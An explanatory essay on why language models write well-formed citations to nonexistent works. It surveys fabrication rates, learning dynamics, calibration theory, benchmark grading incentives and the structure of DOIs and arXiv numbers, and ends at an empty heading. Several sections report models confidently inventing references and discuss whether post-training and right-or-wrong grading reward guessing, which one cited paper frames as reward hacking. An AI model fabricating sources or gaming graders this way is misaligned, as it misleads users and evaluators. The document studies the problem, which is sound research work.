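# Why language models write well-formed references to works that do not exist

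## What a reference contains and how it can fail

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text so far. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them to find, complete and format references. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began to report that it produced correctly formatted academic citations to articles that do not exist. Language models also invent court cases, web addresses and software packages. Researchers call such plausible but false output hallucination.

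In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by the recency, frequency and monetary value of their purchases. The request included each paper's journal, volume, number and pages. The model returned a reference to a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. The article does not exist, though parts of the reference are real.

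Chitturi and Raghunathan are the surnames of two real researchers, who published together in 2007 on emotion and product preferences. Their first names are Ravindra and Rajagopal, so the initials GPT-4.1 supplied, P. and B., are wrong. The title began "RFM and CLV: Using", like a 2005 article by Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee (CLV is customer lifetime value), but then continued differently, with "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The journal, the *Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice*, is real. Niimi names no source for Sciandra and Sikora, and treats the end of the title and the numbers (volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10) as fictitious. The volume number is still plausible, because the journal's volume 14 is dated 2013, which would put volume 12 in about 2010 or 2011.

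Niimi concludes from the resemblance that GPT-4.1 probably combined several real entries, but we cannot tell from the output alone whether the name Chitturi came from the 2007 article or somewhere else.

### Four outcomes

A reference is a string presented as identifying one work or resource: a citation, a web address, a package name, or a DOI (digital object identifier, the registered code of a publication). Its referent is the work or resource it identifies, if one exists. A bibliographic reference has several fields (title, authors, venue, year, volume, pages and DOI), and some can be right while others are wrong. A model recalls a detail if it produces it because it learned that particular detail in training, and composes a detail if it produces one that fits the pattern without having stored or retrieved it.

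A correct reference points to a real work and gets every field right. A corrupted reference points to a recognisable real work but gets at least one field wrong. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a 2021 conference paper that cites Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Kenny and Keane did publish a paper on twin systems at the venue given in the reference, but under a different and much longer title. A patient search finds it.

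A fabricated reference is well formed but refers to no real work. It is a composite if its fields come from several real works, as they seem to in the RFM case, and wholly fabricated if nobody can trace its parts to particular works. A likely example of the second kind, which Xu and colleagues give from a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, is "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in a *Journal of Software Engineering*. How many fabrications count as composites depends on how thoroughly one searches for the parts. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the parts were easy to find because the prompt included example papers. Every citation that Grok 4 Fast produced for the field of artificial intelligence was invalid, and most combined pieces of those papers.

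Corrupted references are harder to separate from fabricated ones, because the details in a single reference can match different works. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, report a model that gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper (PubMed is the main index of medical literature). They call this a partial match because the title is correct. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, counted a work as real only if both title and authors matched or nearly matched. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a discrepancy as an ordinary error if the reference still identifies the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one.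 By that rule, the orthodontics number could well count as a fabrication.

A title search alone can overstate how often models fabricate references. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models fill gaps in scientific texts with citations and used software to look for each title in a bibliographic database. Claude Opus 4.8 then used web search to check 100 of the unmatched titles from each of two models. For GPT-5.1, 21 were real works that the software had missed, 51 were real works with inaccurate titles, and 28 were fabrications. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 3, 24 and 73. Counting every unmatched title as a fabrication would overstate the number of fabrications more than threefold for GPT-5.1 and by about a third for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

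Corrupted references can also far outnumber fabricated ones. In a test on orthopaedic guidelines, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) were fabricated and fewer than half were entirely correct. The rest, more than four in ten, referred to real papers but had details wrong or missing.

### Why researchers study references

False claims in ordinary prose take a lot of work to study because someone has to extract each claim, find evidence and weigh it. References avoid most of this work because a cited work either exists or does not, and public indexes cover much of the literature. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), citing work by Russinovich and colleagues, puts the cost of automated checking at a few cents per paper.

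A search can fail even when the cited work exists. The title may contain a typing error, the software may have misread the PDF, or the work may be in a journal that no index covers. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million published citations through a program that flagged 2,530 as suspect. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking those. They found that 1,301 were valid and another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic material, so about 70% of the flags were false. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICLR also reported a significant rate of false positives when it screened its 2026 submissions with an automated checker.

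Asking a language model whether a reference is valid is not a reliable check. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with online search switched on, and the models' average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Checking that a cited paper exists also doesn't show whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim as more common than citing a nonexistent one, and harder to detect. But checking existence is the useful test for studying where invented details come from, because it leaves little room for argument about whether a detail is invented.

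### The scale in published papers

Zhao and colleagues applied the test to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three repositories of preprints and working papers (arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science and law) and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles. Their software extracted each title, searched for it in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, and found matches for 95.1% of the references. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, then removed strings that were not academic references, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. It also repaired badly extracted titles, and a second search with these reduced the share to 1.54%. A final search on Google Scholar found some of the remaining references.

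The remaining references were not necessarily hallucinations, since people garbled references long before chatbots. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from the proceedings of a 2021 conference, but those proceedings contain no such paper. They also found the same invalid version of a reference in 16 papers, which can happen when authors copy from each other's bibliographies.

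The rate of unmatched references stayed fairly level until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues attribute that level to ordinary error and count only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. They estimate 146,932 non-existent citations in the four collections for the whole of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

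The subtraction cannot show whether any single reference is fabricated, and it works only if ordinary errors stayed about as common after 2022 as before. If authors had started to cite more material that the indexes miss, some of the excess would be references to real works. This seems unlikely to explain most of the excess, which rises with the estimated use of language models in writing across the subfields of arXiv (a correlation of 0.44) and also from paper to paper. The count can also be too low, because a search by title accepts every reference that attaches the wrong authors to a real title.

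The author names in the excess references resemble those in the RFM case, but on a large scale. Some are apparently made up, and the borrowed ones tend to belong to prominent researchers. The names were 22.2% less likely than those in real citations to match any existing researcher. The researchers they did match had 68.8% more publications than those in comparable real citations.

A separate audit in *The Lancet* reached much lower numbers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that it found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of about 97 million references checked. The audit covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number and counted individual cases, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a surplus. These differences presumably explain part of the gap. There is no dispute that fabricated references are becoming more common. *Hallucination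 Detector* (2026) reports that in the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security and found invalid citations in an average of 0.89% of papers for 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% for 2025. Of the 739 invalid citations they confirmed by hand, 603 were untraceable and 136 were faulty references to real works.

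### Rates for particular models

Published papers show what got past authors and reviewers. Tests on the models themselves give much higher rates, and the rates vary wildly.

| Test | Model | Task | Fabricated or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, April 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Short papers on 42 topics | 55% |
| | GPT-4 | Same | 18% |
| Xu and colleagues, models of 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Lists of computer-science papers | 14.2% |
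| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Same | 21.8% |
| | GPT-5 | Same | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | 59.5% |
| Topaz and colleagues, April and July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missing reference in a biomedical passage | 10.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same | 13.0% |
| | Five models first released in 2026 | Same | 35.3% |

Walters and Wilder's figures are now dated, but two of their findings are still relevant. Among the references to real works, 43% of those from GPT-3.5 and 24% of those from GPT-4 contained a substantive error, most often in the numbers. Only 2% of the fabricated journal articles named a journal that does not exist.

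Xu and colleagues tested 13 models and found rates of invalid references from 14.2% to 94.9%, with Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the highest. They asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in a fixed format, and they describe the results as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate of everyday use. The results combine runs with and without online search, which made no consistent difference. The set-up evidently matters a great deal, since half of GPT-5's computer-science references were invalid, while the orthopaedic test of ChatGPT-5 found that 7% were fabricated.

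Topaz and colleagues tested models without search, so the references had to come from parametric memory, meaning what a model can produce from its trained weights alone. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it abstained on 52.1% of the prompts by saying "I don't know" or leaving a field blank. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained in 14.9% of its responses, and every other model did so in fewer than 3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest full accuracy, with every field correct in 54.6% of its responses.

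None of these tests includes the models of autumn 2026, so the older rates can't be assumed to apply to them. The nearest evidence is about statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put 500 questions from Thai court cases to 33 models and checked every section of law that the models cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.2 cited one nonexistent section out of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon cited one out of 3,692. Small models such as Nemotron 3 Nano did far worse. Real sections are easier to cite than real articles, because sections are numbered in sequence and a guessed number will often match one that exists. A section that exists may still be the wrong one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the court's own citations, the best model working from memory scored only 0.60, though some of the extra sections that models cite are relevant law that the court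 did not need.

General factual tests support the same conclusion. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a set of factual questions from many fields, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly, the highest score, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest "hallucination rate", 4%. The name is slightly misleading, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, a rate of 4% means one wrong answer and 24 partial answers or abstentions. A model can therefore have a low rate despite answering few questions correctly, provided that it abstains on most of the others. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, 8%.

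### Inside the model

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. This is next-token prediction. The probability of a whole reference with tokens t₁ to tₙ is a product:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given those before it. Whether the work exists can affect that probability only through any traces of the work left in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

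Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

Naboulsi compared base and post-trained versions of the same open models and found that the rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training. Requesting citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions. Post-training may reward answers that merely look well sourced, but Naboulsi did not vary the reward and grants that plain instruction-following could explain the results, since a model that does what people ask will supply citations on request. Consistent with this, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found no formal citations in 3,030 responses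 to prompts that did not request any.

Between input and output, the text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector of typically thousands of numbers, which the next layer takes in and transforms. Researchers can record these vectors and ask what information they carry. The usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

s = w · h + b

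where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, say author names that are right and author names that are wrong, and then see whether the score s separates new ones. If it does, the hidden states carry information about the property in a form that is easy to read off. Whether the model makes any use of that information is a further question. Failure is ambiguous too. A probe that researchers trained on one task may do no better than chance on another, and Naboulsi's plan treats such a result as a failure to transfer rather than as proof that the signal is absent.

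The standard score for a probe, or for any other detector, is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three fabricated references the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real ones 0.6 and 0.2. The fabricated reference scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one fabricated and one real reference (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.0. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a classifier that uses only the text of a reference and reaches an AUC of 0.876, or 0.834 on references from a model absent from its training data. It relies mainly on the number of authors listed, which is lower in fabricated references.

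A detector with an AUC of that size can still raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated, a detector that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the 990 real ones raises 107 alarms, of which 99 are false.

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers link to a recognisable concept. To test whether the direction affects the output, they can steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction v to the hidden state while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. If the text changes in the way researchers would expect from the concept, that is evidence that the direction helps to produce the text, which a probe alone cannot provide.

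## Why training teaches the form before the facts

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that includes many references. Each one is an example of the format, with surnames near the start and the volume before the pages. But only references to a particular article can give its page numbers, and some omit them.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the next token in a reference is the number of an article's first page. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. If the model learns that a page number belongs there, and that 500 numbers are equally plausible, the loss falls to ln 500, or about 6.2. Learning this pattern helps with every reference in the corpus.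 To remove the remaining 6.2, the model has to learn this article's page number, which helps only where the article comes up.

A model that has learned the form of an answer but not the fact can still produce one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were in the requested format, but all were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

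### The order of learning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested directly whether models learn general patterns first. In real text a model can often infer one fact from another, so they invented people whose attributes were unrelated. The default population had 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. They picked the attributes at random from fixed lists, such as lists of 200 universities and 500 companies.

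Each biography consisted of six sentences in random order, one for each attribute. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers kept five of these out of training and used them for testing, so that a model could not pass the test by repeating a memorised sentence. They trained a small model of 44 million parameters on 16,000 batches of 128 biographies, or about 32 biographies per person.

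A model with no information about individuals can do no better than give each university on the list a probability of 1/200. Zucchet and colleagues call the loss of such a model the no-knowledge baseline. A model can achieve a lower loss only by learning something about particular people.

The model reached the baseline very early. By then it could complete "received their education in" with a real university, but it could not match universities to people. The loss then stayed flat for a long time, and the model began to connect attributes with names only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. This fits the idea that a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can learn that attributes belong to particular people at all. The pattern also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, with models of up to 400 million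 parameters, and with a recurrent network instead of a transformer (the usual design of a language model).

The model's attention changed during the plateau, although the loss barely moved. Attention is how a transformer uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. Early in training, the model made little use of the person's name when predicting an attribute, but it used the name more over the course of the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues then trained new models with attention patterns copied from an older one. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. With patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps, it did worse than with patterns from before any learning. This is probably because the early patterns concentrate on the words that indicate the type of attribute, which are enough for a well-formed guess but don't help the model find the right person.

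The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were absent from the training data. Shortly after the plateau, its loss on these unfamiliar people rose above the no-knowledge baseline because it gave high probability to particular wrong answers. It would have scored better by spreading its guesses evenly. So confident errors about unfamiliar people appeared at about the same time as knowledge of the people in the training data. The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had trained on, so a detector could in principle identify some of these errors.

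When the researchers continued training on people missing from the original data, performance on the original population collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. A real corpus is far messier, so I would not carry over the timings, but the order of learning is what we would expect from the arithmetic of the loss.

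### Why a well-trained base model errs

Kalai and colleagues argue that base models will produce some false statements even if their training data contain none. If so, confident errors about unfamiliar people are not just a flaw of small models. The proof does not depend on the transformer design or on predicting one word at a time, so neither explains the errors.

The central idea is that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Kalai and colleagues turn recognition into a test they call Is-It-Valid. Divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half of the test items are valid strings, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting a string whenever it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|,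 where |E| is the number of errors. The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a string the model generates is an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings, so |V|/|E| is tiny when wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it accepts and how often those strings occur in the training text.

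The proof covers the two ways to misclassify an item. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates this one more than twice as often as it appears there. If the model rejects valid strings that make up 30% of the training text, they make up 15% of the test, since only half the test is valid text. A calibrated model gives all the strings it rejects, valid or not, about the same 30% in total. The valid ones get at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| altogether, which is very little, so nearly all of the 30% goes to errors.

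For the unknown page number, the bound is almost equal to the model's actual error rate. One of 500 pages is right, 499 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/500. That is just below the threshold of 1/499, so the model rejects every page, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. δ is zero because the model accepts nothing. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/499, or about 0.998, and the actual error rate is 499/500, or 0.998.

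The argument now depends on whether δ is small. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A small δ is a much weaker requirement, since δ compares totals at a single threshold. Suppose a model gives the accepted strings too little probability in total. Then multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier, so when δ is large, this simple adjustment would still improve the model. They also reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Those results are for multiple-choice questions, though, where the model only has to choose a letter.

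### Facts that appear once

How often should we expect such errors? For this, Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of all the others. No pattern helps with these. A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

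err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The singleton rate matters because of an estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If you remove one training example at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is exactly the singleton rate. The rate therefore estimates how often the next example will concern a fact that is new to the model. The theorem predicts errors on facts that never appeared in the data, not on singletons, all of which an ideal learner would get right.

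Suppose 1,000 training statements each give the first page of an article, and 200 of them are the only statement about their article. The singleton rate is then 0.2, and about one new question in five will concern an article that is absent from the data. A guess among 500 pages is almost always wrong, so we should expect a calibrated model to be wrong about 20% of the time. The denominator counts statements, not distinct facts. If the data held 1,000 distinct facts, 200 appearing once and 800 five times each, there would be 4,200 statements and the rate would be only 4.8%.

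The 20% is an estimate, and the theorem does not guarantee it with so few examples. At N = 1,000, the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is about 2.4, which puts the lower bound far below zero. With 100 million statements and 20 million singletons, the term is 0.015. If each question has 499 wrong answers, a perfectly calibrated model must then err at least 18.1% of the time. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model would err at most 20.1% of the time, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

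The theorem extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which had a similar form but did not include questions or the option to answer "I don't know". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined that earlier bound in a controlled setting. Its most useful result is that deliberately miscalibrating a model to put more probability on well-learned facts reduces hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in the earlier work, that calibrated models must hallucinate and that they do so at roughly the rate of missing facts. It also points out that one version of the bound no longer constrains the hallucination rate once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unobserved claims.

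### How well the theorem fits references

Kalai and Vempala doubted that their bound explains invented article titles. There are far fewer articles than training documents, and even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training data, though this was an informed guess rather than a count. On that basis, they saw no statistical reason why a model would have to invent titles. They suggested limited capacity as another possible cause, because the weights have to encode much more than titles.

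An example in the later paper also fits the theorem poorly. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the right university but the wrong year, 2002. DeepSeek gave another title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama a third, at MIT in 2007. The real title should appear in more than one place online, by Kalai and Vempala's own reasoning.

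The theorem's ideal learner memorises a fact after one appearance, but real models do not. In one experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the rest. At the default batch size, the model saw about 89 biographies of each celebrity and 11 of each other person. It was reliably right about the celebrities but only around 50% accurate on everyone else. A larger model might need fewer repetitions. Still, counting the works that appear only once in training can badly understate how many references a model will get wrong, and accuracy should keep improving with repetition well after a work's second appearance.

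The fields of a reference also differ in how arbitrary they are. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a book's date as its example of an arbitrary fact, since no rule dictates that *The Shining* came out in 1977. But a year is much less arbitrary once the volume number is given. In the RFM reference, volume 12 left only 2010 or 2011. With one wrong answer, |E| is 1, so the term 2/|E| equals 2 and the bound rules out no error rate. This is reasonable, because a blind guess would be right half the time. A first page number is much closer to the theorem's assumptions.

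Kalai and Vempala show that their bound can apply separately to different types of fact. This suggests counting singletons separately for each field of a reference, because a title may appear in hundreds of bibliographies while its issue number appears in two or three. The assumption of error-free data also fails, because published bibliographies contain wrong references, sometimes the same one in many papers, and a model can learn these as easily as correct ones.

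More importantly, the bound does not force errors on a model that abstains. Suppose the model answers "I don't know" to the question about the unknown page, although the training text always gives a number. It makes no errors, but it puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in that text, so δ is 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a simple machine that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

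### Why guessing survives post-training

In Naboulsi's comparison, post-trained models fabricated far more often than their base versions, even though post-training could teach models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 1-in-500 guess at a page number has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine use right-or-wrong grading. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

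Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* reports OpenAI figures from one test in which GPT-5 abstained on 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. GPT-5 therefore got 22% right and o4-mini 24%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

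Kalai and colleagues propose to keep the existing benchmarks but state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The preprint misprints the 3 as 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes.) At a target of 50%, GPT-5's answers would earn −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's −51. Both would have done better to abstain on everything, although neither was answering under that rule.

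Stating the target matters because developers will never agree on one correct penalty. When the penalty is stated, a single model could in theory do best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. When it is hidden, a model that answers less often does best on some tests and one that answers more often does best on others.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Training a model to follow any confidence target a user states is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the target during training and failed to produce a consistent strategy.

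Models that receive a target also follow it imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained more when its confidence was lower or the stated threshold was higher, but it underweighted its confidence. When its confidence rose by one percentage point, that offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), the sharpest published reply to Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucination results from the transformer's structure and that incentives affect only how it appears. It reports that a base model still hallucinates without those incentives, and concludes that models need an external source of truth. The base-model result is a weaker rebuttal than it sounds, because Kalai and colleagues also hold that base models hallucinate without such incentives. They use grading only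 to explain why hallucination persists after post-training. The two sides still disagree about whether abstention cures the problem or only hides it.

A more practical objection is that abstaining can withhold correct answers. A model that is 60% confident in every page number it gives, and right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. Yet to meet a target of 75%, it would have to withhold every answer, including the correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, and that many claimed reductions in hallucination come from refusing more often rather than from telling right answers from wrong ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a wrong answer need not be a random guess and that a confident answer can be false. Better scoring alone would not help a model that confidently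 gives the wrong page.

The evidence that grading leads models to invent references is still indirect. The ten benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, and none tests citations, so the habit of guessing would have to carry over from those tasks to bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Naboulsi designed his study to do that by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response is different, so missing knowledge alone can't easily explain a difference in its behaviour.

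## Which parts of an identifier can be guessed

Like a reference as a whole, an identifier such as a DOI or a web address has some parts that follow a rule and others that a model has to memorise. Many issuers publish their rules, so we can calculate how much information a model lacks when it has learned only the rule.

### The arXiv number

arXiv gives each paper a number of the form YYMM.NNNNN. The first four digits are the year and month, and the five after the dot are a serial number that starts again at 00001 every month. A paper from September 2026 therefore has a number beginning with 2609. Nothing in the number depends on the paper's subject, authors or title. (Until March 2007 the number began with the name of a subject archive, such as hep-th for theoretical high-energy physics. arXiv dropped this partly so that it could reclassify papers more freely.)

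Suppose a model knows that a paper appeared in September 2026 but never learned its serial number. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 40,363 submissions that month. If the model knows how far the serial numbers run and has no reason to prefer one of them, its chance of picking the right one is 1 in 40,363, or about 0.0025%. The missing information is

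log₂ 40,363 ≈ 15.3 bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, so finding the paper would take about 15 such answers. In the units of the training loss, the gap is ln 40,363, or about 10.6, spread over the tokens of the serial number. These figures are slightly approximate because arXiv counts submissions rather than assigned numbers.

The gap has grown with arXiv. The 9,869 submissions of September 2016 correspond to 13.3 bits, and the 20,569 of September 2024 to 14.3. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions for October 2026, which correspond to 15.4 bits. Each doubling adds one bit, and the latest took only two years.

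The month may also be missing, since many references give only the year. If all twelve months were as busy as September 2026, not having the month would add 3.6 bits, for a total of 18.9. The exact day would narrow the range, because serial numbers run roughly in order of submission. If submissions were spread evenly over 30 days, about 1,345 candidates would remain, or 10.4 bits. Details of the paper's argument would not help predict its serial number.

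### DOIs and PubMed numbers

A DOI has a prefix and a suffix, separated by a slash. The prefix is "10." followed by a number for the registrant, which is usually a publisher. The registrant chooses the suffix, which can be any length. The DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, a 2017 handbook chapter, calls a DOI an "opaque string" from which nobody should infer anything. That rule is for people using DOIs, and publishers have often built DOIs that are fairly easy to interpret. Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, lists real examples in its guide *Constructing your identifiers*.

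| Publisher | Example | What a full citation supplies | What is left to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society | 10.1103/PhysRevLett.88.088302 | Journal, volume, article code | Nothing |
| Oxford University Press | 10.1093/ageing/29.1.57 | Journal and, apparently, volume, issue and first page | Nothing |
| Academic Press | 10.1006/jmbi.1998.2354 | Journal and roughly the year of acceptance | Order of acceptance |
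| University of Chicago Press | 10.1086/301055 | Publisher's prefix | The whole suffix |

A model could work out the DOI of a *Physical Review Letters* article from the full citation, even if it had never seen that DOI. For a University of Chicago Press article, it could work out only the prefix.

Models follow such patterns when they invent references. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, a 2023 test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gives an example in which GPT-4 cited a nonexistent 2017 article in the medical journal *BMJ*, with the article code j2449 and the DOI 10.1136/bmj.j2449. Both details fit the journal's conventions, since its article codes for 2017 begin with j and its DOIs end with the article code.

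Crossref now recommends random suffixes, because people and software may use patterns to predict DOIs that nobody has registered. Yet its example of good practice, 10.3390/s18020479, appears to follow a pattern. The DOI of article 3768 in volume 18 of the journal *Sensors* is 10.3390/s18113768, which evidently consists of an s for the journal, the volume, a two-digit issue number and the article number. Crossref's example should then be article 479 in issue 2 of the same volume. The publisher's page for *Sensors, Volume 18, Issue 1* (2018) lists 317 articles. If a model had learned that issue's article numbers, but not which one belonged to a given article, it would need another 8.3 bits of information to pick the right one, far fewer than for an arXiv paper.

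A DOI also contains nothing that would reveal an error, because the DOI Foundation deliberately left check digits out of its system. In an ISBN, the number on a book, publishers calculate the last digit from the others as a check, so a random string of the right length fails nine times out of ten.

PubMed numbers have even less structure. The US National Library of Medicine assigns them roughly in order as records enter the database, and they have up to eight digits. They contain no code for the journal, the authors or the date. The date a record entered PubMed can narrow the range, but the library adds more than a million records a year, so the year alone still leaves about 20 bits to guess.

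### Identifiers that follow from other identifiers

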